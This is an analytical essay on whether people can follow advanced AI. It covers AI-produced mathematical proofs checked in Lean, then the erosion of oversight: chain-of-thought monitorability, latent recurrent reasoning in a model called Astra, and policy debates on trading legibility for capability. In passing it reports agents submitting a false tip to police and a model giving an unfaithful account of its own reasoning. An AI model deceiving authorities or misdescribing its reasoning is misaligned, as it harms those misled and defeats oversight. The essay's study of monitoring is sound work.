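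Physicists have found it easier to follow AI when it does familiar kinds of calculation. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 research problems with unpublished solutions, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get nearly 90% right. When the team showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in the human solutions. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50.

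Andreas Karch, who had written one of the mistaken solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers for errors each day. In this case, experts could follow the model's objections well enough to accept that they had been wrong. But this was more likely because Raju had asked for well-defined calculations rather than a new theory.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

In mathematics, people can be certain of a result without being able to follow it. Lean is a programming language in which someone can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains why this is strong evidence but needs some care when AI wrote the code. Before relying on such a proof, people have to ask four questions:

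- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not another one?
- Does the proof avoid exploiting a bug in Lean?

The first question matters because a computer will accept a proof of a trivial theorem that has been given an impressive name. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's code accidentally defined a prime as any odd number, the theorem would be easy to prove, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, as in 100 = 1 + 99. Lean would accept the proof, although it would not show anything about actual primes.

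This question arose when OpenAI proved in October 2026 that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of a five-member outside committee, which found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

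The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. This bears on how alien the proof is, because part of it extends earlier human work. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the code's definitions with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and the code with the informal version of the argument.

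This doesn't mean that physicists in general understand the proof, which runs to 1,147 pages according to the Chinese site Huxiu. The committee plans meetings to help people understand the new developments, first for its own extended group and eventually for the wider community. Physicists already assumed that the theory exists, so they may learn more from the methods than from the conclusion.

### Proofs that experts absorbed quickly

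Other AI proofs became understandable within weeks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced several hundred mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A smooth formula approximates the number of primes up to *x*, and the full hypothesis implies that its error is not much more than √*x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion. The weaker version allows an error of about *x*^*c*, for some fixed *c* below 1.

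Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. By October 19, specialists had begun to unpack the AI's proof and found that it didn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". People had missed a connection between ideas they already had. The proof partly relied on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered, which must have made it easier for them to follow.

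In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal model at Anthropic had produced, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long conjectured that no method could solve it in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. They also conjectured that no method could find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points in substantially fewer than *n*³ steps. The paper disproves both conjectures.

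The speed-up is tiny in practice. In Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper, the exponent for 3SUM falls from 2 to 1.9992 and the one for shortest routes from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first change would save about 1% of the steps if nothing else changed. But the two researchers presumably had to understand at least the central parts of the model's argument to strengthen it. Their proof is simpler than the model's and gives a stronger result.

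### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to follow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that the proof had passed all four tests. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two of the programs that checked it have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

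*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, which also covered a broader version of the hypothesis and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

The written version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. He also said he had deliberately let the proof grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

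The proof's length is therefore a poor measure of how hard the result has to be to follow. The first version was probably well below the trade-off frontier described earlier, since a shorter proof would be just as correct. Making it legible mostly takes labour, as it did when Kim and Lee had a second model rewrite the first model's solutions.

### How much of it people can follow

Mathematicians can already follow the overall plan of the announced proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent guide, divides the argument into 14 components and describes it as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps.

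The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. Each relevant zero is a complex number, and its real part β determines the size of a fluctuation in the primes, which grows roughly like *x*^β. The hard estimate shows that a certain combination of sums over primes never rises above

*x*^(1/2 + 9ε)

within certain ranges of *x*, where ε can be as small as one likes and the ranges can begin as far out as one likes. A zero with β = 0.75 would produce swings of about a billion when *x* is a trillion, while the estimate allows little more than a million. The first of the two later steps uses this conflict to rule out every zero with β above 1/2. The second uses a symmetry: a zero with β below 1/2 would have a mirror image above it, so all the relevant zeros must have β equal to 1/2.

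The estimate itself is much harder to follow. It uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, in chains of about √*x* links. When *x* is a trillion, that is a million lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length, which surprised him. He also explained the chain's purpose in terms that number theorists know. It imitates a device from an older proof of a similar theorem, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of that device.

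By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that builds on this guide and on another mathematician's simplification, but it also leaves out the proof of an arithmetic bound. Neither account fully proves the hard estimate, so people still depend on the Lean code for it.

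We can't yet tell whether that part contains alien concepts. The known ingredients come from human mathematics, and Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people know all of that well, so a proof this broad can be difficult even if every concept in it is familiar. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof is too long, broad and rough to tell yet whether it contains new ideas of wider use. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields.

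Mathematicians largely agree about the current situation. According to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tao and the Fields medallist James Maynard expect that understanding the proof will take time. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge thinks the argument will become far simpler, perhaps very soon, and intends to help explain it. A shortened version of the Lean proof appeared within five days, though a shorter program isn't necessarily easier for people to read.

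A human proof released the same day shows how a readable argument differs from a checkable result. Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a proof of the same hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI. He wrote it for people to read, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Mathematicians could therefore be more confident in the 17 million lines that nobody had read than in a text that specialists could work through.

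### Which cases become famous

In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that people "can't – or don't – understand". Answers that people can't understand are different from answers they don't yet understand. Experts had made progress on the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, and the Riemann proof already had partial explanations in early December, when it was only about two weeks old. The fact that people don't yet understand all of it is weak evidence that they can't. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compares the event to Move 37, the unlikely AlphaGo move that Cheung also cites. But players could study that move on a single board, whereas an unfamiliar idea in this proof might be spread over thousands of files.

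The examples people discuss are also a selected sample. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its October release of 722 manuscripts, which the company grouped into 372 families of results. Quanta Magazine singled out the quasi-Riemann proof partly because human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. The experts had good reason to unpack it, since most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. If experts study only the most important results, or those closest to their own work, nobody learns how many of the other results they could have followed.

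Selection could also bias the sample the other way, toward results people can't follow. A 17-million-line proof of the most famous problem in mathematics makes news partly because nobody can read it, while a model's clear two-page proof of a minor lemma may get no attention. A fairer estimate would come from drawing AI results at random, giving experts a fixed time with each, and testing whether they could explain the argument or use it to prove something new.

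Nearly all of these cases also come from fields where people can recognize a better answer without understanding it. Games have winners, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Krenn and colleagues list similar conditions for discoveries like theirs: an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. These cases therefore can't show whether results become harder to check as systems improve, because a result that nobody could check would seldom be included. If a system could already project a city's population in 2080 better than any demographer, no one could yet count that as a superhuman result.

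## What experts expect and which trade they would accept

Nobody can measure a system's legibility before it exists, so much of the debate about future models rests on expert judgement. How much weight that judgement deserves depends on who the experts are, what they knew at the time and how researchers questioned them.

### Twenty-five interviews

The most systematic study is *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from frontier AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They conclude that current ways of overseeing AI depend on properties that are likely to erode unless developers act. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, these properties include reasoning in text and internal representations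 that people can interpret.

The team rated how badly each problem would damage a source of oversight, from low to extremely high, and how likely it was to do so. For likelihood, they used the PHIA yardstick, a British government scale that gives each verbal label a range of probabilities. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. If ten problems have that rating, six or seven should occur, so people can eventually check whether the ratings were too high or too low.

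However, the ratings are the team's own judgements, not an average of 25 estimates. Taylor also notes that the experts do not necessarily endorse the recommendations. Some experts chose anonymity, which may have let company employees speak more freely but prevents readers from taking their interests into account.

The group of 25 is also small. If 15 of 25 randomly chosen experts held some view, the share of all experts who hold it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and these 25 were not chosen at random.

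The team is more confident that oversight will weaken than that any particular problem will occur, because it found more than twenty ways this could happen. If each of twenty problems had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if all twenty had the same cause and occurred together or not at all, the chance would be 10%. Many of these problems share causes, such as more training and greater capability, so the true figure depends on how closely they are linked.

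Recent forecasts in this field have underestimated the pace of change. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed the no-CoT horizon that researchers had forecast for 2028. This is only one model's result, but it gives little reason to think that experts have overestimated the pace.

### Will latent reasoning take over?

The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in activations will replace those that reason in text. UK AISI expects that if this happens, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear.

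*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists reasons for and against a transition to "neuralese", meaning latent reasoning over long chains of recurrence. Latent reasoning is strictly more powerful in the limit, and good step-by-step methods might be easier to learn directly in the weights. But people still rely heavily on language even if it isn't their main medium of thought, and nobody had made such models work at scale despite considerable effort. Greater depth also makes a model slower to produce each word.

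Companies could have financial reasons to use recurrence or to avoid it. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that recurrence can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. But the output would be slower, unless the model also needed fewer words.

Experts may disagree partly because they mean different things by "take over". Modest looping is already in use. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. Having leading models work for hours without writing anything readable would be a much bigger change, and the experiments with small models don't show that it would improve performance. An expert could be confident that looping will spread and still doubt that written reasoning will disappear.

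### How far will non-human concepts matter?

The interviewees also disagreed about the extent and impact of non-human concepts, and one could be large while the other is small. A model might use dozens of unfamiliar concepts to predict how proteins fold, but decide whether to follow a user's instructions using concepts people know well. A single unfamiliar concept could also matter a great deal if it affected most of the model's decisions.

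Taylor recommends testing separately whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether any change makes it harder to build tools that read its activations. Experts who expect alien concepts rely mostly on theory, since nobody has confirmed an example, while those who don't expect them rely on tools that tend to find familiar concepts.

### Weighing legibility against other goals

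In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), 41 researchers jointly ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them alongside capability and safety when deciding whether to train or release a model. The researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but they wrote as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

They don't ask developers to preserve monitorability no matter what else is lost. If it declined during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model and lose whatever the later training had gained. But a small loss of monitorability might be justified if supervising a model's reasoning made its behaviour dramatically better. The researchers also warn that a firm commitment to keep chains of thought as they are could rule out better safety methods.

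The main weakness of this position is that it doesn't say how much monitorability a company may give up for a given gain in performance. Suppose a new design raises a model's test score by two points and lowers its monitorability score by 0.05. One company could accept that trade and another could reject it, and both would have followed the advice. A company also gains directly from better performance, while outsiders bear much of the risk. In the researchers' defence, they described the understanding of monitorability as still at an early stage, and a fixed rule based on poor measurements could have been badly wrong.

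The argument over Astra shows how much room the 2025 paper's advice leaves for disagreement. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides had co-written the paper, including Pachocki. Constantin adds that the European Union's code of practice turns the paper's request for reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Redwood Research (2026) would go further and have outsiders verify what companies report about how much latent reasoning their designs allow.

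The 41 signatures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they show only what the signatories could agree to recommend. Their paper also isn't independent of the later interview study, because Joseph Bloom of the AI Security Institute co-wrote both.

### Ruling out recurrence

Some researchers would not let companies make this trade at all. When *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend.

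Adler was responding to a leak, before Pachocki had commented on Astra's depth, so his statement is better evidence of which rule he wants companies to follow than of how opaque Astra is.

*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues for a taboo on any design that feeds the results of one run into the next as something other than natural language, rather than a rule that permits such feedback up to some maximum depth. It draws the line there because an ordinary model can feed its results back only as written words.

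A maximum depth is easier to raise a little at a time. A company that had accepted a limit of 10,000 on opaque serial depth could argue that 10,320 makes no practical difference, then use the same argument for 11,000. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on a related worry, that a looped model might have a "dial" that is set low today but easy for the company to turn up under competitive pressure.

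The strongest reply is that looping is a poor proxy for opacity. The rule forbids running 22 layers twice but allows 44 separate layers, which give about the same unwritten depth. Supporters of the rule can answer that adding separate layers requires more memory and new training, whereas a company might add loops to a finished model with almost no extra memory or training. Whether the extra loops would help has to be tested, and the answer may vary by task, as it did for Geiping and colleagues' model.

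Following the rule might take fairly little extra computation, since looping saved so little in the controlled comparisons. But the rule might achieve less than its supporters hope. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and OpenAI's later finding about perplexity supports his view.

### Slowing down when confidence falls

Pachocki accepts that reliance on written reasoning is diminishing and would adjust the pace of development instead of fixing the design. In *An Alien Mind*, he writes that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed", and he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes to recover some confidence in monitoring by combining written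 reasoning with monitors that read activations.

Following this policy also means giving up performance. Banning recurrence produces a somewhat weaker model for a given amount of computation, while holding off on scaling means not building a stronger model until people can monitor it.

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to continue quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI built by others, but he does not think this excuses recklessness. Critics can object that "as needed" does not specify a score or event that would make OpenAI stop. The company released Astra even though its tests had found the model less monitorable than the previous one. Pachocki would like governments or outside auditors to enforce shared safety standards, which would make the promise depend less on OpenAI's judgement.

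OpenAI's chief scientist has access to results that outsiders lack, and he had little commercial reason to write in the essay that his company's models are becoming harder to monitor, so that admission is credible. His view that architecture is not the main cause favours his employer, so outside evidence matters more for that claim.

OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the text to look acceptable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their models on it. This trade denied users a readable account of the model's reasoning so that OpenAI's researchers could keep a more informative one. The joint paper acknowledges the same dilemma but makes no recommendation on whether companies should show users the text.

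### Accountability

In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) reject trading legibility for capability. They argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They begin with incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

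That case shows why reasoning can matter as well as results. Knowingly giving the police false information is usually worse than making an honest mistake, even if the two reports are identical. If an AI agent sends the report, its reasoning may show whether it invented the information, misread a document or followed someone's instructions. Each explanation could make a different person or company responsible.

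One reply is that the law can assign responsibility without this information. Courts judge people's intentions from their words and conduct, without seeing inside their brains. A legislature could also impose strict liability, requiring companies to pay for any damage their agents cause, whatever the reasoning behind it. That would compensate victims, but it wouldn't show investigators what had gone wrong. Wildeford notes that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face.

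A more serious difficulty is that accountability requires faithful reasoning. A court might confidently blame the wrong party if it relied on a clear but false account, like Claude's description of carrying the 1 when it adds.

Accountability also depends on how long people have to read a model's reasoning. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, calls a process opaque if the responsible person cannot survey its steps in time. A thousand pages of sound reasoning could be opaque to an operator who has ten seconds to stop a payment, but not to a court with a year to examine them. Legal arguments for legibility may justify keeping complete records without requiring that anyone can follow a model as it works.

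### Judging by outcomes alone

At the other extreme, some would accept almost any loss of legibility for better results, since people often can't explain their own thinking either. Cheung's argument against brain-like models tends toward this view.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that neural networks name things in a similar way to people, who can recognize a human being without being able to state a rule that covers every case. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by bringing him a plucked rooster. Demichelis concludes that complete transparency is impossible, and that forcing a network to follow rigid rules would remove the flexibility that makes it useful.

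This is a good argument against demanding a complete explanation, but not against asking for a partial one. Demichelis favours partial interpretations, and one of his examples shows their value. If every wolf in a set of training photographs stands in snow, an image classifier may learn to recognize snow instead of wolves. It would still get excellent results on similar photographs, but someone who checked which pixels it relied on could discover the mistake before it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

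The comparison with people also leaves out our long experience of how doctors and drivers fail. Different doctors make different mistakes, but if a hospital network uses one model everywhere, the same unfamiliar error can occur in every hospital at once. No judge can describe everything that happened in his or her brain, but people still ask judges for written reasons because others can examine those reasons and appeal against them.

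An outcome standard works best where errors do little harm and soon become visible, or where a computer can check each result. It can't be used to judge a long-range forecast until the outcome is known.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence would resolve them: whether latent reasoning will take over, what caused Astra's decline, to what extent stronger models use non-human concepts, and how well a record of good results predicts behaviour in new situations. The choice between a ban on recurrence and a depth limit is also partly factual, because it depends on which rule companies would keep under pressure.

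People could still disagree about values. Suppose everyone agreed that a legible design needs 15% more computation and reduces the yearly chance of a serious undetected failure from 3% to 2%. One person might think the lower risk justifies the extra computation, while another might care more about the medicines that the same computation could help discover. If the second person instead thought the risk would stay at 3%, they would also disagree about the facts, and an experiment might resolve that.

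O'Keefe and Winter's position also raises the question of whether people are entitled to know why a system acted even when its decision was correct. This is a question of values, so measuring performance cannot answer it. How much the answer matters in practice depends on how much performance a system loses by being legible. If a legible system performed as well as any other, even someone who cared only about outcomes would have no reason to object to it.
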